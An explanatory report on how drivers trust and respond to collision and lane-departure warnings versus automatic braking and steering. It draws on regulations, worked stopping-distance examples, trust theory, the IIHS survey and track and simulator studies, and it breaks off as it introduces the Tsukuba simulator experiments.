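# Driver trust in warning systems and in systems that brake or steer

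## How warning systems and intervening systems work

Driver-assistance systems monitor the road around a car and help its driver avoid a crash. Some only alert the driver, while others brake or steer the car themselves. Ordinary drivers now use both kinds, often in the same car, so researchers have a long record of how people treat each.

Most of that record concerns two warning systems and two intervening systems. Of the warning systems, forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver to a likely collision ahead but leaves the braking to the driver, and lane departure warning (LDW) alerts the driver when the car leaves its lane without a turn signal. Of the intervening systems, automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision ahead is imminent, usually after a warning. Lane departure prevention (LDP), which makers often sell as lane keeping assist, briefly steers or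 brakes to return a drifting car to its lane.

Early front crash prevention systems only warned drivers of a possible collision, and early lane systems only warned them that they were leaving their lane, according to Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, a study of which systems American drivers leave switched on. Nearly every new passenger vehicle in the United States now has forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking as standard. The share of model lines that offered lane departure warning, with or without lane departure prevention, rose from 20% in model year 2013 to 88% in 2023.

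### What each system senses and does

Forward collision warning (FCW) uses radar, a camera or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to track whatever is in front of the car. Software calculates the distance to the object and how fast the gap is shrinking, and triggers an alert when a collision looks likely. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes FCW this way in the preamble to its 2024 rule on emergency braking, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, and adds that FCW alone does not brake the vehicle. The regulation itself, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a steady red symbol near the driver's line of sight and a sound of 6 to 12 pulses a second, 15 to 30 decibels louder than the cabin noise, with the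 car's other audio turned down.

AEB uses the same measurements. Most front crash prevention systems first warn the driver and build up brake pressure, then brake if the driver does not respond. Mueller describes this sequence in *Advanced driver assistance*, written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. AEB can also add force when the driver brakes too gently.

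Lane departure warning (LDW) and lane departure prevention (LDP) rely on cameras that follow the painted lane markings. When the car is about to drift across a line and the turn signal is off, LDW sounds a tone, shows a light or vibrates the wheel or seat. LDP makes a small steering correction or lightly brakes the wheels on one side. Snow or worn paint can keep both systems from working.

### A rear-end crash, second by second

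Front systems depend on a quantity called time to collision (TTC), the gap to the object ahead divided by the closing speed:

TTC = gap ÷ (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h, or 45 mph) and 100 metres behind a stationary car has a time to collision (TTC) of 5 seconds. If the car in front is moving at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and there is no finite TTC, however small the gap. A driver who tailgates at matched speed would therefore get no warning from a system that used TTC alone until the car in front braked. The American test procedure accordingly uses a TTC of 5.0 seconds to set the starting distance for tests with stopped and slower-moving cars, but specifies a following distance in metres for the test in which the lead car suddenly brakes.

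Suppose the car doing 72 km/h is approaching the tail of a stationary queue while its driver looks at the navigation screen. The timings are illustrative. At 100 metres nothing happens. At 48 metres (a TTC of 2.4 seconds), the warning sounds. A driver who reacts in one second, the delay that eCFR prescribes for the tests with manual braking, presses the pedal with 28 metres left. If the driver has not braked by 20 metres (a TTC of 1.0 second), AEB brakes. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react presses the pedal at 18 metres, after AEB has started braking.

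Hard braking on dry asphalt slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). With less room, it hits the obstacle at a speed of √(v² − 2ad), where v is the speed before braking, a the deceleration and d the distance available. Both calculations assume that braking reaches full strength at once, so they slightly underestimate the stopping distance and the impact speed.

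| Who brakes | Gap when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | Impact at 72 km/h |
| Driver, 1.0 s after the warning, hard | 28 m | Stops 3 m short |
| Driver, 1.0 s after the warning, at 5 m/s² | 28 m | Impact at 39 km/h |
| Driver, 1.5 s after the warning, hard | 18 m | Impact at 38 km/h |
| AEB alone | 20 m | Impact at 32 km/h |

With a warning alone, braking half a second later or too gently turns a stop into a serious collision. AEB starts braking too late in this example to prevent the crash, but its result does not depend on where the driver is looking. In a car with both systems, the slow driver's foot reaches the pedal a tenth of a second after the brakes have come on, so that driver could easily believe that they did the braking themselves.

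Automatic braking can reduce damage even when it only slows the car before a crash. Mueller describes two IIHS demonstration crashes in which a Mercedes hit a stationary Chevrolet, first at 25 mph and then at 12 mph to imitate the effect of its automatic braking. The damage fell from about $28,000 to $5,700.

Some real systems stop in time to avoid a collision, and others do not. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA's reply to carmakers who had petitioned against its rule, gives results from an IIHS test in which vehicles approached a stationary car at 70 km/h. The share that avoided contact in every run rose from 10% for model year 2023 to 56% for model year 2024. The rule requires vehicles to avoid contact from speeds up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, but makers can choose when braking starts and how hard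 it is. To comply, the car in the example would have to start braking at least 25 metres away, at a TTC of 1.25 seconds instead of 1.0.

Small differences in when braking starts can have a large effect on impact speed. In its petition, the carmakers' association cited lower-speed tests of three vehicles in which the TTC at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. In the example, braking 0.15 seconds later raises the impact speed from 32 to 41 km/h, and braking 0.15 seconds earlier lowers it to 20 km/h. Most carmakers are due to comply with the rule from September 2029. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed a delay to 2031 because current systems still have difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

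A drift out of lane is more gradual. If a car travelling at 90 km/h drifts sideways at half a metre per second, LDW sounds as the tyre touches the line. A driver who begins to steer one second later is already half a metre over the line and 25 metres further down the road. With LDP, the correction starts at the line, and if it cancels the sideways motion within a second, the tyre goes a quarter of a metre over before the car turns back. With LDW alone, a sleeping driver crosses a 1.5-metre shoulder in three seconds and leaves the pavement. Mueller notes that many drivers in lane-departure crashes are asleep or otherwise incapacitated, and that even an intervention will probably need some follow-up from the driver. After LDP turns a sleeping driver's car back, the car can drift again.

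### Where a warning ends and an intervention begins

A warning system can change how the car moves only by prompting the driver to act, while an intervening system brakes or steers the car itself. If the driver's hands and feet stay exactly as they were when a device triggered, and the car moves as it would have without the device, then the device has only warned. In the example, the car still hits the queue at 72 km/h with FCW, but at 32 km/h with AEB.

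Several devices are hard to classify by this test. One is the brake jerk, a brief application of the brakes meant to make the driver look up. A jerk of 3 m/s² lasting 0.3 seconds reduces speed by about 3 km/h, so strictly it is an intervention, though its purpose is to warn. European law for trucks and buses classes it as a warning. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) lets makers choose whether the driver can interrupt an ordinary warning, but requires that the driver be able to interrupt one that works through the brakes, as with emergency braking. In the definitions that Eurlexa (2022) reproduces, the emergency braking phase begins when the system issues a braking demand of at least 4 m/s².

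For cars, a proposal to amend the United Nations braking regulation would draw the line between warning and intervention at a braking demand of 5.0 m/s², while permitting higher demands for short durations during the warning, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026). Regulators classify braking by force and duration, but for a study of trust it makes more sense to classify a brake jerk by where its benefit comes from. Nearly all of that benefit depends on the driver then pressing the brake, so the jerk counts as a warning. However, drivers who dislike it are objecting to being braked, so their complaints are poor evidence of how people feel about warning sounds.

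A vibrating steering wheel is a warning. It does not steer, so the car keeps drifting if the driver does nothing. Most of the makers whose cars Cox and colleagues inspected use vibration for lane warnings, while Hyundai and Kia rely mainly on sound. Drivers also feel lane departure prevention (LDP) corrections through the steering wheel, so they may not always know whether the car has warned them or steered.

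A steering nudge is still an intervention even if it is light enough for the driver to hold the wheel against it. The rules for overriding it vary by system, but they matter only when the driver resists the correction. If the driver does nothing, lane departure prevention (LDP) corrects the car's path, unlike lane departure warning (LDW).

AEB that always warns first acts as a warning system and then as an intervening one. The UN rule for heavy vehicles, as published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, has the system brake "in the event that the driver does not respond to the warning". The driver's chance to respond depends on the time between the warning and the braking. The UN proposal for cars asks for a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, or when braking starts if the danger appears too late for that. Even with a 0.8-second warning, a driver who takes a full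 second to react will find the brakes already on. For that driver, the warning serves more to explain the braking than to offer a choice, and the system is in effect an intervening one.

LDP and AEB also differ from two features that drivers easily confuse with them. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set gap to the car ahead by controlling the engine and brakes, and lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Both run for as long as the driver leaves them on, whereas AEB and LDP act only for a moment and the driver must then resume full control at once. Mueller therefore does not count brief interventions as "automation". She puts adaptive cruise control and lane centering each at Level 1 on the 0-to-5 scale from the engineering body SAE International, and at Level 2 when they work together.

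Sources use these terms differently. *Driver Warning Technologies and Partial Vehicle Automation Save Lives and Money*, a Carnegie Mellon University policy brief (Caldwell, Harper and colleagues, 2021), calls AEB a Level 1 feature and describes "lane keeping assistance" as keeping the car within its lane, which sounds more like lane centering than LDP. Mueller's usage fits the scale better, since the scale's Level 1 requires assistance "for extended periods". The difference matters because a finding that drivers lose attention during an hour of lane centering does not automatically apply to a system that steers for one second.

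### The four systems on a scale of automation

A framework widely used in human-factors research can show how warning systems differ from intervening systems. It comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a machine's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. An older scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation along a single line of ten levels, but this framework lets each function range separately from fully manual to fully automatic, so a machine can be highly automatic in one and manual in another.

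All four car systems highly automate the first two functions. Sensors collect the data, and software calculates the time to collision (TTC) or predicts a lane crossing. Forward collision warning (FCW) and lane departure warning (LDW) partly automate the decision, because the alert implies a response (braking or steering back) but the driver can choose another. The driver carries out the action manually. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane departure prevention (LDP) automate both the decision and the action for a second or two. On the older ten-level scale of automation, AEB with a warning is close to a middle level, where the machine acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.

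A sensing error can affect either a warning system or an intervening one. A stray radar echo can trigger a needless beep in one car and needless braking in another with the same radar. If everything else were equal, any difference in how drivers react to the two errors would reflect the difference between a system that warns and one that acts.

### Why a clean comparison is rare

Comparisons of warnings and interventions seldom hold everything else equal, because almost nobody drives a car that has the intervention without the warning. American law requires forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) together. NHTSA's rule uses "AEB" for the combination of the warning, the automatic braking and the support for a driver who brakes too weakly. The European definition, in the General Safety Regulation on EUR-Lex, mentions only detecting a potential collision and braking,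 so two studies of "AEB" can be about different things. Lane systems also combine warning and intervention. *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on Emergency Lane Keeping System (ELKS)* (2024), a superseded draft on GlobalAutoRegs, defined emergency lane keeping as a departure warning combined with a corrective steering function. Makers also tend to sell several warnings as one package, as Caldwell and colleagues observe, so a driver's opinion of one may affect their opinion of the others.

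Comparing cars that have only FCW with cars that have both FCW and AEB shows what braking adds to a warning, but not how drivers would react to braking without a warning. Drivers also experience warnings more often than automatic braking. In the example above, the warning comes 1.4 seconds before the brakes, so drivers who react in time hear the alert but never feel the car brake for them. Differences in how people regard FCW and AEB may therefore partly reflect how often each activates.

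Cox and colleagues found exceptions in some Hyundai and Kia models, on which the driver can keep the collision warning and turn off the braking, and in Ford, Mazda and some Volvo cars, which allow lane prevention without the lane warning. European rules on EUR-Lex provide for cars with hydraulic power steering to carry lane departure warning instead of emergency lane keeping. None of these cases alone allows a fair comparison between warning and intervention. Drivers who choose the warning-only setting have already formed an opinion of the braking, and cars with only a warning tend to be older than the cars they are compared with, or mechanically different. Experimenters can make a fairer comparison in a simulator or on a test track, where they decide which drivers get a warning and which get automatic braking.

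## Trust, compliance and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Many later researchers have adopted this definition. It is narrower than everyday usage, in which trust can mean that a driver expects a system to work, enjoys having it, pays extra for it or leaves it switched on. For a driver, the goal is to avoid a crash, the uncertainty is whether the system will detect the stopped car ahead, and the vulnerability is what happens if it does not. A driver who has already seen the stopped car and begun to brake does not depend on the system, so trust hardly matters.

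Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, within a sequence they take from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system lead to an attitude towards it, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow. Trust therefore differs from liking, acceptance and use. A driver can hate the tone of a lane departure warning (LDW) and still expect it to sound whenever the car drifts. Acceptance is willingness to have the system in the car, which may depend as much on price as on trust. Use means that the system is on, and a driver who has never opened the settings menu uses whatever the maker switched on by default.

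Trust can also be too high. Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between trust and a system's real abilities. In the earlier example of a car approaching a queue, automatic emergency braking (AEB) softened the crash but did not prevent it, so a driver who expected AEB to stop the car would be overtrusting it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours because the crew did not step in after its automated navigation failed. As an example of too little trust, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. They also ask how specific a person's trust is. Some drivers trust the warning but doubt the braking, while others trust "the car" as a whole, and a survey of the second group would show no difference in trust between the two systems.

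### Two ways of responding to a warning

People can show trust in a warning system both when the alarm sounds (compliance) and when it stays silent (reliance). In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer had students sort items in a simulated production task with the help of a warning indicator. He varied how well the indicator predicted the right answer and how close it was to what the students were judging. The students partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings, but they kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. From these results, Meyer suggested that compliance and reliance are two dimensions of trust in warnings, and he developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

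Compliance is taking the action a warning is meant to prompt when it sounds. Reliance is taking fewer precautions because the system is silent. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes reliant operators as people who turn to other tasks and count on the system to alert them to a problem. A driver with forward collision warning (FCW) complies by braking when it beeps, and relies on it by looking at the navigation screen for longer because it has not beeped. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any dependence on automation.

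Compliance and reliance can change separately because an alarm and a silence carry different information. Suppose a car closes in on slower traffic 1,000 times, and 10 of those approaches call for hard braking. The table compares three invented warning systems. Its last two columns use the formula that Douer and Meyer give for the best possible response:

β = (1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of braking needlessly ÷ cost of failing to brake)

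Here p is the probability of danger once the driver knows whether the system has warned. The threshold β is how strong the evidence from the driver's own view of the road must be before they brake. With a β of 10, the driver brakes only if the scene is at least ten times as likely in a dangerous approach as in a harmless one. The table assumes that failing to brake in danger is 100 times as bad as braking needlessly, and that errors in the driver's view are independent of errors in the system's sensors.

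| System | Danger when it warns | Danger when it is silent | β after a warning | β after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: catches 9 dangers, gives 9 needless warnings | 1 in 2 | 1 in 982 | 0.01 | 9.8 |
| B: catches 9 dangers, gives 90 needless warnings | 1 in 11 | 1 in 901 | 0.1 | 9.0 |
| C: catches 5 dangers, gives 5 needless warnings | 1 in 2 | 1 in 198 | 0.01 | 2.0 |

Without a system, β would be about 1. Because system B gives more needless warnings than system A, its driver should want ten times as much evidence before braking at an alarm, but the extra warnings barely change what silence means. System C's missed dangers make silence about five times as dangerous but don't change what an alarm means. A sensible driver would therefore comply less with B and rely less on C. Real drivers follow this logic only roughly, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether false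 alarms reduce compliance with collision warnings, as *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes.

Douer and Meyer measure trust from behavior, using the distance between a person's two thresholds. Someone who ignores the system has the same threshold whether it warns or not. In their experiment, students judged whether rectangles came from a longer or a shorter group, helped by a red or green indicator. When the students' own judgment was poor and the indicator was accurate, the best strategy required a distance of 3.9, but the students averaged 2.0, so by this measure they trusted the indicator too little.

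Compliance does not prove trust. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that researchers define compliance and reliance purely by observable behavior, without implying that trust causes either. For example, a driver may brake at a warning beep because the noise startled them.

### Restating the pair for a car that acts

Automatic emergency braking gives the driver no instruction to comply with, because the car is already braking. The driver can still let the braking continue or override it, leave the system on or turn it off, and watch the road more or less closely. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review by Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, uses "intervention" for taking over from the machine and "verification" for checking what it is doing.

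| | Warning system | Intervening system |
|---|---|---|
| When it triggers | Driver brakes or steers, or ignores it | Driver lets it act, or overrides it |
| While it is silent | Driver watches the road more or less | Driver watches the road more or less |
| In the settings menu | Driver keeps it on or turns it off | Driver keeps it on or turns it off |

The first row is the hardest to compare. Drivers have to act to brake at a warning, but they don't have to do anything to let AEB brake. In the example of the queue, AEB brakes for about 1.4 seconds before the impact, so a driver who needs between 1 and 1.5 seconds to react has almost no time to decide against it, and failing to override it is poor evidence of trust. Chancey and Handley argue in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* that trust can affect whether people depend on a system only when they face a clear choice and some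 risk. AEB involves plenty of risk but very little choice. Lane departure prevention (LDP) leaves more choice because the driver can hold the wheel against the correction.

Watching the road looks the same with forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB). But a driver who looks away with AEB is relying on the car alone, while with FCW the driver is also relying on themselves to brake after the warning.

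A single trust score can hide differences in how a driver uses each system. Suppose a driver rates her car's forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) equally, at 1 on a scale from −2 to +2. The warning sounds about twice a week, and each time she looks up and moves her foot to the brake. She looks away from the road no longer than she did before, because she would still have to do the braking. AEB has never braked for her, but she believes that it would, so she reads messages in slow queues. On the narrow lane to her house she turns AEB off and leaves the warning on, because a friend's car once braked there for a hedge, and a needless stop with a van close behind would bother her in a way that a needless beep would not. She complies with FCW without relying on it, and she relies on AEB in slow queues but refuses to have it on the lane. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust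 in AI, gives a simple explanation for such differences: people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive before they form an intention to depend on something.

### Trust scores from cars on the road

In 2016 the IIHS, the insurers' research institute, measured trust in systems already on sale. It invited 108 of its employees to borrow cars, and 26 men and 28 women aged 26 to 70 volunteered. More of them worked at the institute's rural site in Ruckersville than in urban Arlington, Virginia. They used an Audi Q7, a Honda Civic, an Infiniti QX60 or a Toyota Prius as their own car, most of them for several days at a time. Twenty-nine people tried one car, 24 tried two and one tried three. Between March and July they reported driving 33,584 miles.

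Each driver first had a briefing on the systems and their limits, then a familiarization drive of about half an hour. On that drive they deliberately left the lane to experience the lane warning, but the researchers did not stage a collision warning or automatic braking. After returning the car, the drivers gave their level of agreement with five statements about each technology:

- they were suspicious of its "intent, action, or outputs";
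- its actions would have a harmful or injurious outcome;
- it was dependable;
- it was reliable;
- they could trust it.

Answers ranged from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The researchers reversed the scores for the first two statements, so that a higher number always meant more trust, and then averaged all five scores.

| Technology | What it does | Average trust | Range of individual scores |
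|---|---|---|---|
| Side-view assist | Shows or warns of vehicles alongside | 0.98 | −0.4 to 2.0 |
| Forward collision warning | Warns | 0.71 | −1.0 to 2.0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Controls speed and following distance | 0.67 | −1.8 to 2.0 |
| Lane departure warning | Warns | 0.53 | −1.2 to 2.0 |
| Active lane keeping | Steers | 0.20 | −1.2 to 2.0 |

Drivers did not strongly trust any of the technologies. They trusted active lane keeping significantly less than forward collision warning, adaptive cruise control or side-view assist. The difference in trust between active lane keeping and lane departure warning was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

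Of the two lane systems, drivers trusted the one that steered less than the one that warned. Taking action does not seem to lower trust by itself, because adaptive cruise control also acts and scored almost the same as FCW. The lower trust may instead reflect drivers' complaints about active lane keeping. They said that it recognized lane markings inconsistently and that its steering felt inappropriate or uncomfortable, and they complained even more often about its controls and displays.

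Trust in some technologies differed by make of car. Side-view assist scored 1.23 in the Honda and 1.17 in the Audi, but only 0.58 in the Infiniti, where drivers complained of false alerts for guardrails and mailboxes. The Infiniti was also the only one of the three to add a sound when the driver signaled towards an occupied lane. Adaptive cruise control scored 0.93 in the Infiniti and 0.30 in the Honda, whose drivers described late and harsh changes of speed. Trust in FCW did not differ significantly among the four cars, even though Honda drivers reported at least one warning on 70% of their daily forms, against 10% for Toyota drivers and up to 18% for the others. The Honda's FCW had the lowest trust score, and drivers called it too early and too sensitive.

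The trial cannot compare trust in warnings with trust in automatic braking, because drivers did not rate their trust in AEB, although every car had it. The comparison between warnings and steering is also limited. "Active lane keeping" meant steering assistance above 40 or 45 mph, which the researchers grouped with adaptive cruise control as driving automation. It resembles lane centering more than the momentary corrections of LDP. Only the Audi and the Honda had it, while all four cars had LDW.

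The drivers were also unusual. They worked for an organization that studies crashes, knew the purpose of the trial, and had agreed to keep the technologies on, so nobody could express distrust by switching a system off permanently. Most had a car for five days or less. That may be long enough to judge adaptive cruise control, because in one group of new users trust levelled off after about 3.5 hours of driving. But it is a short time to judge a system that activates only before a crash, and drivers who have never felt such a system brake must base their trust mostly on its reputation.

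### How timing affects trust

The timing of a warning can change how much drivers trust the system. *The impact of trust on driver response to forward collision warning systems* (Abe, 2005) reports five studies, the first three of which compared early, middle and late alarms in collision situations. Early alarms led drivers to release the accelerator promptly and so brake quickly. Middle alarms made braking more consistent than no alarm did. Late alarms could delay braking when drivers had been following at a long distance. Drivers trusted early alarms more than middle or late ones, and their trust fell when an alarm did not come when they expected it.

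In related experiments, drivers responded faster to an early alarm because they released the accelerator sooner. They then took about as long as before to reach the brake. Because they saw a benefit in having more time to think, they gave the system higher trust ratings and tolerated more false alarms. But drivers are less tolerant of early warnings in demanding traffic, which may be why the Honda's early warnings drew complaints instead of extra trust.

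Timing therefore complicates any comparison of FCW with AEB. In the example of the queue, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds after the warning. If drivers trusted that AEB less, they might simply be reacting to how late it acted. Braking at the moment of the warning would match the timing, but many drivers would probably see it as an unwanted intervention, because it would take away a decision that an early warning gives an attentive driver more time to make. Within limits, earlier warnings increase trust, but there is no reason to expect the same of earlier braking.

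### A simulator study that separates warning from braking

*Evaluating Older Drivers’ Reaction to Forward Collision Warning* (Shirani, Olufowobi and Rothermel, 2025) describes a University of Connecticut driving simulator study for people aged 65 and over. Participants, some of them distracted, will face possible collisions in city traffic with FCW only, AEB only or both. The AEB-only condition is the most valuable because almost no production car offers it. The first phase ended in June 2025 and produced the scenarios, questionnaires and ethics approval. It has no trust results because recruitment and testing are part of the second phase.

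The questionnaires show how hard it is to ask the same questions about both systems. After the drive, participants rate the effectiveness, comfort and reliability of the system they experienced, and say how likely they would be to use it in their own car and whether it improved their reaction time to sudden hazards. The question about reaction time makes sense for FCW, but a participant who fully trusted AEB could truthfully answer no. The question about likely use also fits AEB poorly, because "using" AEB mostly means not turning it off. Comfort and likely use are also closer to liking and acceptance than to trust in Lee and See's sense.

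### Whether one score can cover both kinds

The IIHS statements have the same weakness. One is about whether a system's actions will have a harmful outcome. A system that steers could steer the wrong way, whereas a lane warning can at worst distract or annoy, so a driver with equal confidence in both could reasonably rate the warning better on this statement. The average for LDW was 0.33 higher than for active lane keeping. Because each score was the average of five answers, a difference of 1.65 points on this statement alone would account for the whole gap.

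A single statement is unlikely to account for the whole result, because the five answers were consistent with one another for every technology (Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, was above 0.87). But consistency within each technology doesn't show that drivers meant the same thing by "reliable" when they rated a beep and when they rated a steering correction. They may call a warning reliable if it sounds before most dangers, but expect a system that steers never to do so wrongly.

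Averaging the answers raises another problem. The five statements come from a 12-item scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Kohn and colleagues identify it as the most frequently used published questionnaire on trust in automation. Jian and colleagues found trust and distrust to be almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), the validation study tested the scale on AI and found that trust and distrust behave as two separate factors and that a single combined score is inadequate. This matters for systems that act, because a driver might expect AEB to brake in an emergency and also suspect that it will one day brake for nothing. A combined score would not distinguish that driver from someone with no strong opinion either way.

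Kohn and colleagues report that the trust people state in questionnaires does not consistently match their behavior, partly because workload and perceived risk also affect what they do. They suggest choosing a measure based on the aspect of trust being studied.

Trust scores are most useful for comparing systems that do the same job, such as adaptive cruise control in the Honda and in the Infiniti. A gap of a few tenths of a point between warning systems and systems that brake or steer is weak evidence that drivers trust warnings more. It would be more informative to ask drivers separately how likely each system is to miss a real danger, how likely it is to respond when there is none, and how bad each error would be. Researchers could also record how long drivers look away from the road with each system, which does not depend on how anyone interprets a questionnaire.

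## Experiments on responding to a warning and accepting an intervention

A questionnaire can record whether a driver trusts a collision warning, but not whether the driver would brake in time when it sounds. To brake in time, the driver has to notice the warning, look at the road, judge what is happening, release the accelerator and press the brake hard enough, and a failure at any step can end in a crash. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) doesn't need the driver to do any of this, so measuring each step shows how much less effective a warning is because it depends on the driver.

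### From the alert to the brake pedal

Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues (2011), in *A Test Track Protocol for Assessing Forward Collision Warning Driver-Vehicle Interface Effectiveness*, timed drivers' responses to collision warnings for NHTSA. They had 64 drivers from central Ohio follow another car around a test track at about 35 mph. Four times, each driver had to turn away from the road and memorize random numbers on a display near the passenger's headrest, with extra pay for getting them right. During the fourth task, the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a full-size balloon made to look like a stationary car. With about 2.1 seconds left before impact, the driver received one of seven alerts or, in a control group, none. The alerts were combinations of a beep, a light projected near the windshield and a sudden tightening of the seat belt, all taken from cars on sale at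 the time.

The researchers then judged from video whether each driver had responded to the alert. There were eight drivers in each group.

| Alert | Average time until the driver looked up | Responded to the alert | Avoided the balloon car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 s | – | 0 of 8 |
| Light | 1.49 s | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Beep | 1.17 s | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Beep and light | 1.05 s | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
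| Belt | 1.04 s | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Belt and light | 0.74 s | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Belt and beep | 0.59 s | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Belt, beep and light | 0.84 s | 6 of 7 (one video missing) | 4 of 8 |

Most failures came at the first step. Drivers with only the light could not see it while they were reading the numbers, so they looked up no sooner than drivers with no alert. Even among the 47 drivers who had a beep or a belt alert and a usable video, 20 showed no sign of responding, and all 20 crashed.

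Another 11 drivers responded but crashed anyway. Nine of them hesitated first, including two who noticed the alert only after reading two of the numbers. The two who hadn't hesitated looked up within about a third of a second. One braked too weakly at first and took 1.72 seconds to reach full deceleration. The other eased off the brake after realizing the car was a balloon, which is a flaw in the test rather than the warning.

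The alert came about 32 metres from the balloon car. A car travelling at 35 mph needs about 15 metres to stop if it slows by 8 metres per second every second, so a driver who relied on the brakes alone had 1.1 seconds to get from the alert to hard braking. The average driver who got only a beep was still looking at the numbers when that time ran out. The average driver who got both the belt and the beep had half a second left to judge the scene and move a foot to the brake. Only three of the 17 drivers who avoided the balloon car did so by braking alone or almost alone, and the others also steered.

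Once drivers had looked up, the type of alert did not significantly affect how quickly they released the accelerator, braked or steered, or how hard they braked. A better alert seems to work mainly by getting drivers to look back at the road sooner. But with eight drivers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on these later responses.

People also react much faster when they expect an alert. In an earlier phase of the project, eight people from NHTSA's test centre sat in the parked car, watched a monitor and pressed the brake whenever they noticed an alert. They took 0.53 seconds on average with the belt alone, 0.75 seconds with the beep and 1.16 seconds with the light. On the track, drivers with the belt alone took about twice as long just to look up. Reaction times from people who are waiting for a warning are therefore a poor guide to reaction times on the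 road.

The track test was deliberately severe. Participants had to turn their head towards the passenger's headrest for two or three seconds while following another car, with money at stake, which few drivers do in normal driving. The success rate of 17 in 48 for the audible and belt alerts therefore applies to heavily distracted drivers, not to drivers in general.

Responses may also have become slower over the years. *Trends in Driver Response to Forward Collision Warning* (2024) compares three simulator studies from 2008, 2014 and 2023, each with 16 drivers per group, who drove along a rural highway at night and read numbers as a distraction. The median response time with the standard warning rose by about 0.25 seconds between 2008 and 2023. In 2008, a few drivers without a warning reacted before the number task had ended, but in 2023 none did. The paper attributes these changes to drivers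 becoming more complacent about warnings and more distracted by other activities. Groups of 16 people recruited 15 years apart could differ for other reasons, but in the earlier example of the queue, a delay of that size would turn the prompt driver's stop into an impact at 20 km/h.

### Drivers who react before the system does

When drivers are watching the road, they often need neither the warning nor the braking. In *Driver Reactions in a Vehicle with Collision Warning and Mitigation Technology*, Crump, Cades and colleagues (2015) had 16 people drive at 35 mph, 40 feet behind an inflatable car towed by a truck. Some also did a task on a hands-free phone. At one point the researchers released the inflatable car, so that it seemed to brake suddenly. Fourteen of the 16 drivers responded before the automatic braking started. The warning came on for 11 drivers, but seven of them had already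 reacted, so it could have prompted at most four.

The two track studies used almost the same speed but got very different results, most likely because of where the drivers were looking. A phone task can occupy drivers' minds, but it leaves their eyes on the car ahead. Forkenbrock and colleagues used a task that made drivers look away, and nobody avoided the crash without an effective alert. Both kinds of system help mainly in the seconds when a driver is not looking, so an average over all driving does not show this benefit clearly.

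Results were similar in ordinary driving. *Driver Behavior in Response to Forward Collision Warnings Considering Driving Context* (2024), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recorded 14 Tesla owners, 13 of them men, over 27,000 miles. The cars gave 1,429 forward collision warnings, about one every 19 miles. An annotator watched the video of each warning and judged how likely a crash had been.

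Drivers slowed more when the danger was greater. Their speed fell by about 14 mph around warnings where a crash was possible, by 7 mph where one was unlikely and by 4 mph where no relevant vehicle was in the way. Peak deceleration was 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 g respectively (1 g is about 10 metres per second every second). After the less serious warnings, drivers also spent more time looking inside the car, perhaps to check the instrument panel for the reason for the warning.

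But much of this response began before the warning. Speed started to fall about a second earlier, and the share of time that drivers spent looking at the road had been rising for up to ten seconds. The driver and the system were probably reacting to the same traffic. Counting all braking after a warning as compliance would therefore include braking that drivers had already decided on. The recordings cannot show how much of the braking the warnings caused, because no comparison group drove with the warnings turned off.

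### One simulator, with a warning or an automatic action

Between 2006 and 2008, Toshiyuki Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Yoshitomo Nagai of the University of Tsukuba in Japan ran experiments that directly compared a warning with an automatic action. In a simulator, they could give the same drivers either one without the other.

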